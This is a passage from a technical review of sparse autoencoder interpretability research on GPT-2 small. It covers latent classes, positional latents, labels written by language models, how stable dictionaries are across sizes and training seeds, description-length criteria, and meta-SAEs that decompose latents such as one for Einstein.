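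They summarised each set of numbers by its standard deviation, which measures spread, its skewness, which measures whether the longer tail is on the positive or negative side, and its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A latent that raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount would have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1. One that raises ten tokens equally and leaves the rest unchanged would have a skewness of about 71 and a kurtosis of about 5,000.

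Most latents have a roughly normal distribution plus a few outliers, which often form a recognisable group. Latent 6,649, for example, promotes words related to statistics. Bloom and Lin also describe four more unusual classes, partly based on neuron types that Gurnee and colleagues had found in GPT-2 models.

| Class | Statistics | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Large standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Separates about half the vocabulary from the rest, by whether a token starts with a space or a capital |
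| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Similar, but lowers a more specific set of tokens |
| Prediction | High skewness, medium standard deviation | Promotes a recognisable set, such as digits or one form of verb |
| Local context | Small standard deviation, very high kurtosis | Promotes one or a few tokens, such as a closing bracket |

Bloom and Lin found these kinds of latent at layer 8, but they did not count the latents in each class or set exact thresholds, so their work does not show how common each kind is. They were also unsure whether suppression latents are really separate from partition latents. They published the skewness and kurtosis for every layer but examined only layer 8 in detail, which leaves open how the mix changes with depth.

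Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from genetics to find out which set of tokens a latent promotes. The test ranks all tokens from most promoted to most suppressed, then goes down the ranking, adding to a running total for each token in a chosen set and subtracting for each token outside it. If the set is concentrated near the top, the total peaks high. They applied the test to the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness, using sets such as numbers, punctuation, verb forms and common first names. They did not calculate statistical significance, so a high peak is only a reason to look more closely.

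Closer inspection sometimes clarified a latent's role when its dashboard was misleading or unclear. The top tokens listed for latent 89 suggested that it promotes two-letter capitalised tokens, but the full distribution showed that it promotes tokens in capitals more generally. The dashboard for latent 4,467 gave no obvious clue to its role, but splitting the distribution by whether tokens begin with a space showed that it promotes tokens without a leading space.

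In other cases the test was misleading. Latent 2,896 scored highly for boys' names but not girls' names, although boys' names were not the tokens it promoted most. It also promoted titles such as "Mr" and suppressed words associated with women, and it often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". Latent 18,006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but many English words are both, so the scores could not show which set mattered.

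A further difficulty is that GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. A direction that only records which token the model has just read may therefore look as if it promotes that token. Latent 18,206 promotes girls' names but also fires on them, especially on the second piece of a split name, such as "ole" in "Carole". Bloom and Lin could not tell what it was doing. The logit lens also leaves out everything that later layers do with a latent. Four layers have yet to run after a latent at layer 8, and ten after the "President" latent at layer 2.

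Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extend this approach and add an intervention, because the texts on which a latent fires show only a correlation. They compare each latent's encoder and decoder with the model's token matrices and calculate how its decoder direction would affect the next attention layer. They report no results for GPT-2 small.

Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, with the highest share in the first and last layers. In their third model, Llama 3.1, the share rose from almost nothing in the early layers to over half in the last. Gemma 2 is probably a better guide to GPT-2 small than Llama 3.1 is because, like GPT-2, it uses one matrix for both input and output. The shares depend on a cutoff that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer.

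They then set individual latents to zero and measured the change in the logit of the token each was most associated with. For comparison, they removed a latent of matched size that fired at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens. Removing the latent with a coherent group had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This is causal evidence that a latent's token list can predict its effect, although they tested each latent only on the prompt where it fired most strongly.

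### Fifty latents for position

Layer 0 is the only layer where researchers can check a latent against every input it could receive, because the residual stream there is just a token vector plus a position vector. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, ran all the combinations through Bloom's autoencoder. There are about 6.4 million combinations within the autoencoder's training length of 128 tokens.

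To find latents that track position, researchers averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as its score. A latent that activates at the fortieth position whatever the token is gets a high score, while a latent for the word "cat" scores close to zero because it is inactive on nearly every other token.

Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents had substantial position scores. They hardly overlapped with the latents that respond to particular tokens, so the autoencoder had almost completely separated position from token information. The first few positions had their own latents, sometimes several each. Later positions shared a latent with their neighbours, because neighbouring position vectors are very similar and the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for nearly identical directions.

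Their results also explain much of the failure on long texts that Marks and Riggs had found. Before the ReLU, the value of a positional latent varies with position almost like a sine wave, and it exceeds zero only once in the first 128 positions. Past that point, latents for early positions start firing again. Latents for particular tokens also become unreliable. For example, one that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on the token "leep" late in a text. The reconstruction becomes considerably worse than a random vector of similar length. A dashboard built from 128-token prompts doesn't include these later positions, so the arrow latent would appear to fire only on arrows.

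Chughtai and Lau expected position and meaning to mix in later layers, so the neat separation between them may be specific to layer 0. They also cautioned that even if each positional latent has an accurate label, such as a range of positions, a list of these labels leaves out how the position vectors are arranged relative to one another.

### Latents that fire together

A dashboard presents one latent in isolation, which describes it well only if its meaning does not depend on which other latents are active. Bloom suggested studying latents that fire together as a project for beginners. The L1 penalty discourages latents from firing together, but they may still do so where it helps the reconstruction.

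Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, asked how many latents would be better understood in groups. In GPT-2 small they found clusters of latents that fire together and jointly cover a small region of the activation space that has a recognisable meaning. In an October 2024 talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke gave days of the week and position within a web address as examples. Some latents in a cluster combine to describe one thing. For example, one might represent the day and another whether the token begins with a space. Others fire together when the text is ambiguous.

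It is less clear how much this undermines ordinary dashboards. In the talk, Clarke said that latents fire together more often than chance even in large dictionaries, and that only some clusters can be understood by looking at one latent at a time. The summary of the written study is more reassuring, describing the latents as still largely interpretable on their own and the clusters as smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries. Clusters may therefore depend partly on dictionary size rather than being fixed units of the model.

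Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, looked for groups of latents by comparing the patterns of text around each latent's activations, whether or not the latents fire together. They took 2,048 latents from Bloom's layer 6 dictionary and ran them on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including computer code, web addresses, emails and passages in several languages. For each latent, they built a graph whose nodes are the 30 tokens most common near its strong activations, and linked tokens that appeared together at least three times.

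Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared the graphs with a method based on the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard way of checking whether two graphs have the same structure. Each node starts with a number reflecting how often its token occurs alongside the others. In each of three rounds, the method replaces that number with a weighted average of the neighbours' numbers. Two latents count as similar if their graphs end up with similar sets of numbers, even if they share no tokens. They then sorted the latents into ten clusters.

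As a check, they labelled each latent by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. They then measured purity, the share of latents whose label matches the most common one in their cluster. Clusters based on the graphs scored 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clusters based on decoder directions and 0.854 for clusters based on how often each token appears. They present the graphs as an additional view because the graphs produced clusters dominated by letters and decoder directions did not.

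The advantage over decoder directions may be even smaller than it looks. The clusters based on decoder directions scored 0.754 both across all ten clusters and across only those dominated by symbols. This would happen if symbols dominated all ten. In that case, about 75% of the latents would have the "symbols" label, and putting every latent in one cluster would also score 0.754. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of structure that simpler methods miss, and it does not test whether GPT-2 small uses that structure.

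### Labels written by language models

On Neuronpedia, many latents have one label from GPT-3.5 and another from GPT-4o-mini. Sometimes the two agree, as with latent 6,531 of layer 7, which is labeled "days of the week" and "references to specific days of the week". But latent 22,413 of layer 11 is labeled "phrases related to questioning or expressing uncertainty" and "repeating characters or special symbols", and neither label has a score.

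Some labels for layer 0 latents cannot be literally right, because no attention layer has acted at that point and the latents have no information about the surrounding words. One example is the label "phrases related to strategic positioning or planning" for the "positioning" latent mentioned above. That latent's other label, which mentions only the word and its variations, could be right. The model that wrote the first label probably described the texts it was given rather than the information available to the latent.

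*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reviews how researchers write and score labels for latents. In a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 reads a few excerpts with the activation marked on each token and writes a short explanation. GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict the activation on each token of new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A cheaper method from EleutherAI, a research group, requires only a prediction of whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. It cost about $1,300 for 1.5 million latents, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

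A bad label can still get a high score. If a latent fires only on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop", the label "stop" is too broad, but it can score well because it covers every activation. Labels for rare latents can instead be too narrow. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about one token in 10,000. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a label that mentions only Socrates would appear perfect. Even a complete label does not show that a latent has a single meaning, because a long enough explanation can list several unrelated meanings.

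Zhang and Wang designed a test to avoid some of these problems. A language model receives a latent's label and three texts, on which the latent is strongly, moderately and weakly active, and must rank the texts by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They also divide latents into quarters by "dominance", a latent's average share of the total activation on a token, and test 20 from each quarter. They argue that an unclear latent harms an explanation more if it accounts for much of the activation.

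They applied the test to more than 600 autoencoders, including 96 from OpenAI's v5 suite for GPT-2 small. Across all of them, the model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. They conclude that dominant latents tend to have more hidden meanings. The results for GPT-2 small alone are mixed.

| Autoencoders for GPT-2 small | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
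|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI v5 (96) | 66.5% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| Trained by Zhang and Wang on layer 6 MLP outputs | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% |

In the v5 autoencoders, the most dominant latents did slightly worse than the others, while in Zhang and Wang's own autoencoders they did better. A wrong ordering does not prove that a latent has several meanings, because the same fairly small language model, Mistral 7B, wrote and judged the labels, and it might fail on a latent with one subtle meaning. Dominance measures activation rather than effect on the model's predictions.

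The v5 scores may also come from much less sparse versions of the autoencoders than the ones OpenAI trained. Zhang and Wang describe these autoencoders as ordinary ReLU ones, but OpenAI trained them with TopK, which fixes the number of active latents. Among the best-scoring v5 autoencoders, the average number of active latents ranges from 193 to 1,492, as one would expect if the evaluation had left out the TopK step.

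Zhang and Wang also looked for redundancy, counting two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the typical autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. The clearest figures for GPT-2 small come from the ReLU autoencoders that Zhang and Wang trained. In the largest, with 65,536 latents, they counted 195,754 near-duplicate pairs in which both latents were in the same quarter, and 97% of these pairs were in the most dominant quarter. About 10% of the latents in that quarter belonged to such a pair.

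Near-duplicate latents can be hard to spot from the texts that activate them most, because they may fire in different places. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction separately to the same set of prompts, both raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

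## Whether dictionaries of different sizes and training runs agree

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing the number of latents and a random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training text. These choices don't change GPT-2 small, so a dictionary can count as a description of the model only if other choices would have produced much the same dictionary. Bloom asked for this kind of check when releasing the twelve autoencoders.

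In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Comparing dictionaries of different sizes tests completeness, and comparing training runs tests uniqueness. To test atomicity, they trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of an existing one.

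### What changes as a dictionary grows

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask and colleagues tested whether splitting is the only difference between small and large dictionaries. If it were, a small dictionary would cover the same ground as a large one in less detail, and the choice of size would hardly matter. They used the size series, Bloom's eight dictionaries for the residual stream before layer 8, which all had the same training text, L1 coefficient and learning rate. In the table, a loss recovered of zero corresponds to replacing the activation with its average rather than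 with zero.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionary grows, but each doubling in size helps less. The first reduces the error by 18% and the last by 6%. From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 (the average number of latents active on each token) stays between 42 and 44, so the larger dictionaries do better because they contain more latents, not because more are active at once.

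The series' dictionary of 24,576 latents is the same size as Bloom's original layer 8 autoencoder, and the main published settings match, but the original has an L0 of 65 and the later one has an L0 of 43. Some other detail of the training or the measurement must account for the difference.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues investigated what the extra latents in a larger dictionary do by moving latents from it into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching. Latents can be moved this way because each active latent adds its direction to the reconstruction. The two dictionaries' learned offsets are almost identical, so exchanging them makes little difference.

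Suppose an activation contains a direction with strength 4, and the smaller dictionary has no latent for it. Leaving it out adds 4², or 16, to the squared error. Adding a latent that supplies the direction at the right strength removes that error. But if the smaller dictionary already supplies the direction, the added latent makes its strength 8 instead of 4, which creates an error of 16 where there was none. A fall in error therefore suggests that the added latent carries new information, while a rise suggests that it repeats information the smaller dictionary already captures.

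Testing every combination of latents this way would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions instead. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. If this was below 0.7, they called the latent novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, because it largely reconstructs something the smaller dictionary already covers.

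They then turned the smaller dictionary into the larger one in two stages. First, they added the novel latents one at a time, which raised L0. Next, they linked each latent in the smaller dictionary to every latent in the larger one with a similarity above 0.7. Some linked groups have more than two latents, for example when one latent in the smaller dictionary matches two in the larger. They swapped each group as a whole, replacing the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger dictionary's. By repeating both stages, they went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings.

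Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) have no close match in the dictionary of 768, so splitting alone can't explain the growth. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduces its squared error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries. On average, the swaps reduce the error further and also lower L0, because the larger dictionary describes the same content with fewer active latents. Most individual swaps slightly increase the error, so a few must reduce it a lot.

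One of the 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues measured both dictionaries' errors on inputs where this latent is active and on inputs where it isn't.

| Dictionary | Error when the latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
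| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Inputs containing "make sure" seem harder to reconstruct in general, since even the dictionary with a latent for the phrase does worse on them. But the smaller dictionary's error rises by twice as much, and the extra 0.296 roughly measures what it loses by having no such latent. The errors follow a similar pattern when averaged over all 657 novel latents. So a small dictionary's error comes partly from things it leaves out altogether, and a researcher who looked only at its latents could not tell that they were missing.

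### Latents with several counterparts

Splitting should link several narrow latents in the larger dictionary to one broad latent in the smaller. Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, where one latent in the larger dictionary is highly similar to several in the smaller, as one would expect if the larger dictionary had learned combinations. For example, the L1 penalty can favour a latent for red triangles over separate latents for "red" and "triangle", because the combined latent makes the description sparser, though it adds no information. Larger dictionaries therefore don't simply get closer to a complete list of the model's features, since some of the added latents capture new information while others combine features the smaller dictionary already had.

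Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give some evidence of how this affects the reading of a text. Working mainly with Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, they compared the latents active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Some of the noun's latents switched off when adjectives were added. If latents stood for separate properties, the adjectives should only add latents and leave the noun's latents active. A combined latent could have replaced the noun's latent, although the model might also represent the noun differently in the longer phrase.

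The threshold of 0.7 makes combined latents hard to count. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as linked to both. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. A mixture of two in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8 would be linked only to the second and look like an ordinary match. Some of the 657 novel latents may therefore be combinations, although the errors suggest that the group as a whole carries new information.

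Cosine similarity is also an imperfect guide because latents with similar decoder directions may fire on different tokens. In Leask and colleagues' two smallest dictionaries, among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar the latents' activations were. There are exceptions in both directions in Pythia-160M. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives would count as a match, although they rarely fire together. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports two latents from separate training runs that both respond to the ends of sentences, but their similarity of 0.65 would be too low to count as a match.

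The right threshold also depends on the model. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 small after looking at which latents reduced the error when added. The same procedure gave 0.4 for two autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. The percentage of latents that match is therefore only meaningful together with the threshold, which may be strict for one model and lenient for another.

### Training runs that differ in the random seed

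When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 small dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match. Braun and colleagues had also reported that their training runs for layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust to a change of seed, which changed both the training text and the starting weights. These results suggested that the seed had little effect.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights.

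Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

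Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, instead of pairing latents one-to-one, gave almost the same result, so the pairing method does not explain the low figures. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer with new seeds. About 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

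Many of these unshared latents are not just noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write explanations for the latents and tested how well each explanation predicted where its latent fires. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its closest available partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A latent can therefore have a good explanation and still not appear in another run.

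Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as they added latents or let more be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. This probably explains much of the conflict with the earlier results, which came from smaller GPT-2 dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. If so, individual latents may depend more on the seed in OpenAI's large TopK dictionaries than in Bloom's, which use an L1 penalty.

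In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one they studied would appear in another training run. The stable latents, those likely to recur, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

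They also found that although individual latents changed from run to run, the small regions of activation space they covered recurred. Suppose the model stores some property in a plane with no preferred axes. One run might describe the plane with latents pointing north and east, and another with latents pointing north-east and south-east. Latents from different runs would have similarities of about 0.71 or less, but both runs would have found the same plane. In such a case, the region is more likely than either pair of latents to reflect the model's own structure.

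### Agreement in GPT-2 small

Choi and colleagues have published the most detailed comparison for GPT-2 small. They trained autoencoders on layer 9 activations from 500 million tokens of web text, using seven methods, three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. They ran each combination with three seeds, which also changed the order of the text.

They paired the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, using only the decoders, and calculated two scores. Decoder agreement is the average cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions. Activation agreement is the average correlation between the activations of paired latents over a sample of tokens. Both scores are averages over all pairs, so they are not comparable with the percentages of shared latents that Paulo and Belrose reported.

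The table gives the results with about 64 latents active on each token. In each cell, decoder agreement comes first and activation agreement second.

| Method | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.73 |
| TopK | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
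| Matryoshka | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| MP-SAE | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.48 |
| iSAE | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.45 |
| ConSDL | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of the dictionary. MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing each to reconstruct what the earlier ones have not. iSAE is a version of TopK that allows negative activations.

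ConSDL, Choi and colleagues' own method, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the best combination of latents in the current dictionary, corrects the strengths that the L1 penalty has pushed down, and then adjusts the dictionary. An extra term discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. In their measurements on Pythia-160M, the search made training about ten times slower than for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder.

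At the two smaller sizes, ordinary ReLU autoencoders from different training runs agree about as well as ConSDL ones do. The comparison slightly favours both methods, because Choi and colleagues chose their training settings partly by how well the decoders agreed. But the gap between ReLU and TopK is in the same direction as in Paulo and Belrose's results. ReLU also reconstructs a little less accurately than TopK at every size in the table, so better reconstruction doesn't imply better agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), another paper from the same month, has the subtitle *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*.

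Agreement also depends on sparsity. In the largest TopK dictionary, decoder agreement falls from 0.80 with 32 active latents to 0.69 with 128. In the largest ReLU dictionary, it rises from 0.42 with about 32 active latents to 0.84 with about 128. The 0.42 is mostly due to dead latents, since 7,243 of that dictionary's 12,288 latents (59%) practically never fire. Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data suggest that two unrelated dictionaries would score about 0.15. If the dead latents score no better than that, the live ones must average about 0.8, which is close to the TopK result.

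Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the score. If two runs each contain five near-copies of one direction, that single shared finding counts as five good matches. This helps explain why MP-SAE's largest dictionary has a decoder agreement of 0.84 but an activation agreement of only 0.48, since about a quarter of its latents are near-duplicates. Choi and colleagues measured the effect on Pythia-160M, using a version of their own method without the term that discourages similar directions. Removing duplicates took out 29% of the latents and lowered decoder agreement from 0.84 to 0.79.

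### Agreement on the wrong answer

Dictionaries from different training runs could agree because they all contain the model's features, or because they all share the same errors. Real activations can't settle this, since nobody knows the model's true features. Choi and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known directions. They drew between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in a 768-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 60 of them with varying strengths. In some versions all the directions were equally common, while in others a few were much more common than the rest. They trained each method on a million of these vectors and compared the dictionaries with one another and with the true directions.

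Methods whose runs agreed were usually also accurate, with a correlation between agreement and accuracy of 0.90 for decoders and 0.99 for activations. But there were clear exceptions for decoders. With 12,288 true directions and very unequal frequencies, separate MP-SAE runs learned similar but wrong directions. Their decoder agreement was 0.60, while their similarity to the true directions was only 0.19, barely above what unrelated dictionaries would get. Their activation agreement was only 0.05, so checking both scores would have revealed the problem.

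Even high scores on both would be weaker evidence for GPT-2 small than for the artificial data. Choi and colleagues switched each direction on independently, so no two directions occurred together unusually often, and a latent for a combination was of little use. In real text, many things do occur together, so training on the same text favors the same combined latents whatever the seed. The runs could then agree almost perfectly on units that GPT-2 small does not use.

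The size series suggests that agreement depends on the training recipe. Dictionaries of the same size share 94% of their latents, but when the size doubles from 768 to 1,536, only 57% of the larger dictionary's latents have a close match in the smaller. Some drop is inevitable, since the larger dictionary has twice as many latents to match. Still, a researcher who varied only the seed would conclude that the latents were very reliable and miss that a different size would have produced many others.

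Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, agreed best across seeds, but its latents changed more with dictionary size than those of a ReLU autoencoder. They compared dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents on four models, including GPT-2 small, and looked only at latents that recurred across seeds. With ConSDL, between 45% and 55% of the latents in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU. On Pythia-160M, for example, a ConSDL latent for plants matched four narrower ones for things like crops and flowers, while the ReLU autoencoder kept nearly the same plant latent at both sizes. The number of active latents also rose from about 32 to about 128 in this comparison, so size may not be the only cause.

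### Choosing a size

If several sizes each give repeatable results, a researcher needs another reason to choose one. Choosing by squared error always leads to the largest dictionary, and so does choosing by sparsity. Taken to its limit, choosing by sparsity would lead to a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text, which would explain nothing.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of error. They imagine sending a set of activations to someone in two parts, first the latents' activations and then the decoder that turns them back into reconstructions. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its length hardly matters. For each activation, the sender must say which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents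 in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂ D bits. If each strength takes B bits, the length for each activation is at most about:

Description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary can lower L0, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require each latent to be understandable on its own, because a short encoding would not otherwise help a human reader.

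They applied the formula to Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder. With 65 active latents, a dictionary of about 25,000 latents and 7 bits for each strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. That figure seems to be a mistake. Naming one of those texts takes 1,999 bits, and they appear to have multiplied this by 7 instead of adding 7, which gives about 2,006. Bloom's autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and partly because it leaves out about 7% of the variance that the other two descriptions preserve.

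The same reasoning gives a rule for when a combined latent is worth having. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each property, or three latents for the first property alone, the second alone, and both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0 because at most one of its latents is active at a time, but its description is not always shorter. The table assumes the most efficient code for recording whether each latent is active and ignores how strongly it is active.

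| How often both properties occur | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of tokens (almost always together) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

When the properties are independent, description length favours separate latents, while sparsity favours the combined latent. When they nearly always occur together, both favour the combined latent. The description-length rule would therefore prevent some of the combinations that worry Leask and colleagues, but only those that save few bits. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 small treats a common combination as one thing or two, because it uses only the activations and not what later layers do with them.

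Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. They trained dictionaries of many sizes to the same error and looked for the one that gave the shortest description. It was a dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents looked like pen strokes that many digits share. Smaller dictionaries had latents for tiny fragments, and larger ones had latents resembling whole digits from the training set.

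The published size series can't be used in the same way to find the best size for GPT-2 small, because its eight dictionaries share an L1 coefficient rather than an error level. By the formula, the description grows from about 580 bits with 768 latents to about 1,040 bits with 98,304, while the error falls by more than half. A fair comparison would require retraining each size with a different coefficient.

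Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. They tested dictionaries of different sizes on eight classification problems, such as telling positive from negative Amazon reviews or recognising the language of a text, with the classifier limited to one latent. No size was best on every problem, and accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with size. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether information about other categories survived. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this test, though not with every increase in size.

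## Autoencoders trained on the latents of another autoencoder

Some latents in the larger dictionaries stand for very specific things. In the size series' dictionary of 49,152 latents, for example, latent 11,329 responds to references to Albert Einstein. GPT-2 small might represent Einstein as a single unit, or the latent might combine simpler concepts such as science, fame and Germany. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) investigated this by training a second autoencoder to break down the latents of the first. The same six researchers and two others later included this work in the paper by Leask and colleagues, as its test of whether latents are atomic.

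### How a meta-SAE works

A meta-SAE learns to rebuild the decoder directions of an existing autoencoder instead of the model's activations. Both are vectors of 768 numbers, so the same kind of network can handle either. The training uses no text at all. In simplified notation, the meta-SAE approximates each decoder direction d as:

d ≈ m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + m₃u₃ + … + b

Each u is the direction of one meta-latent (a unit of the meta-SAE's dictionary), each m is that meta-latent's activation, and b is a learned offset. Almost all the activations are zero.

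The meta-SAE for GPT-2 small has 2,304 meta-latents and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of four active for each direction. It reconstructs 49,152 directions, so each meta-latent is active on about 85 of them on average. The meta-SAE can't store a separate entry for every latent, so it has to use components that many latents share.

The meta-SAE has only 49,152 directions to train on, compared with 300 million tokens for the original autoencoder, so training goes through them many times. Bussmann and colleagues describe 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, or about 667 passes through the set. Leask and colleagues describe 2,000 passes, three times as many, in batches of 4,096. They may have retrained the meta-SAE for the paper, or one description may be wrong.

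### Einstein and "talk"

The Einstein latent activates six meta-latents. The table pairs them, by topic where possible, with the six latents closest to the Einstein direction in the size series' dictionary of 3,072.

| Meta-latent | Coefficient | Latent in the dictionary of 3,072 | Cosine similarity to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
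| Astronomy | 0.25 | Astronomy, especially the Moon and asteroids | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

Most of the meta-latents clearly relate to Einstein, although the last seems to reflect the spelling of his name. The meta-latent for electricity and energy is unexpected, since Einstein is known for relativity. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to relativity and quantum mechanics being rarer topics.

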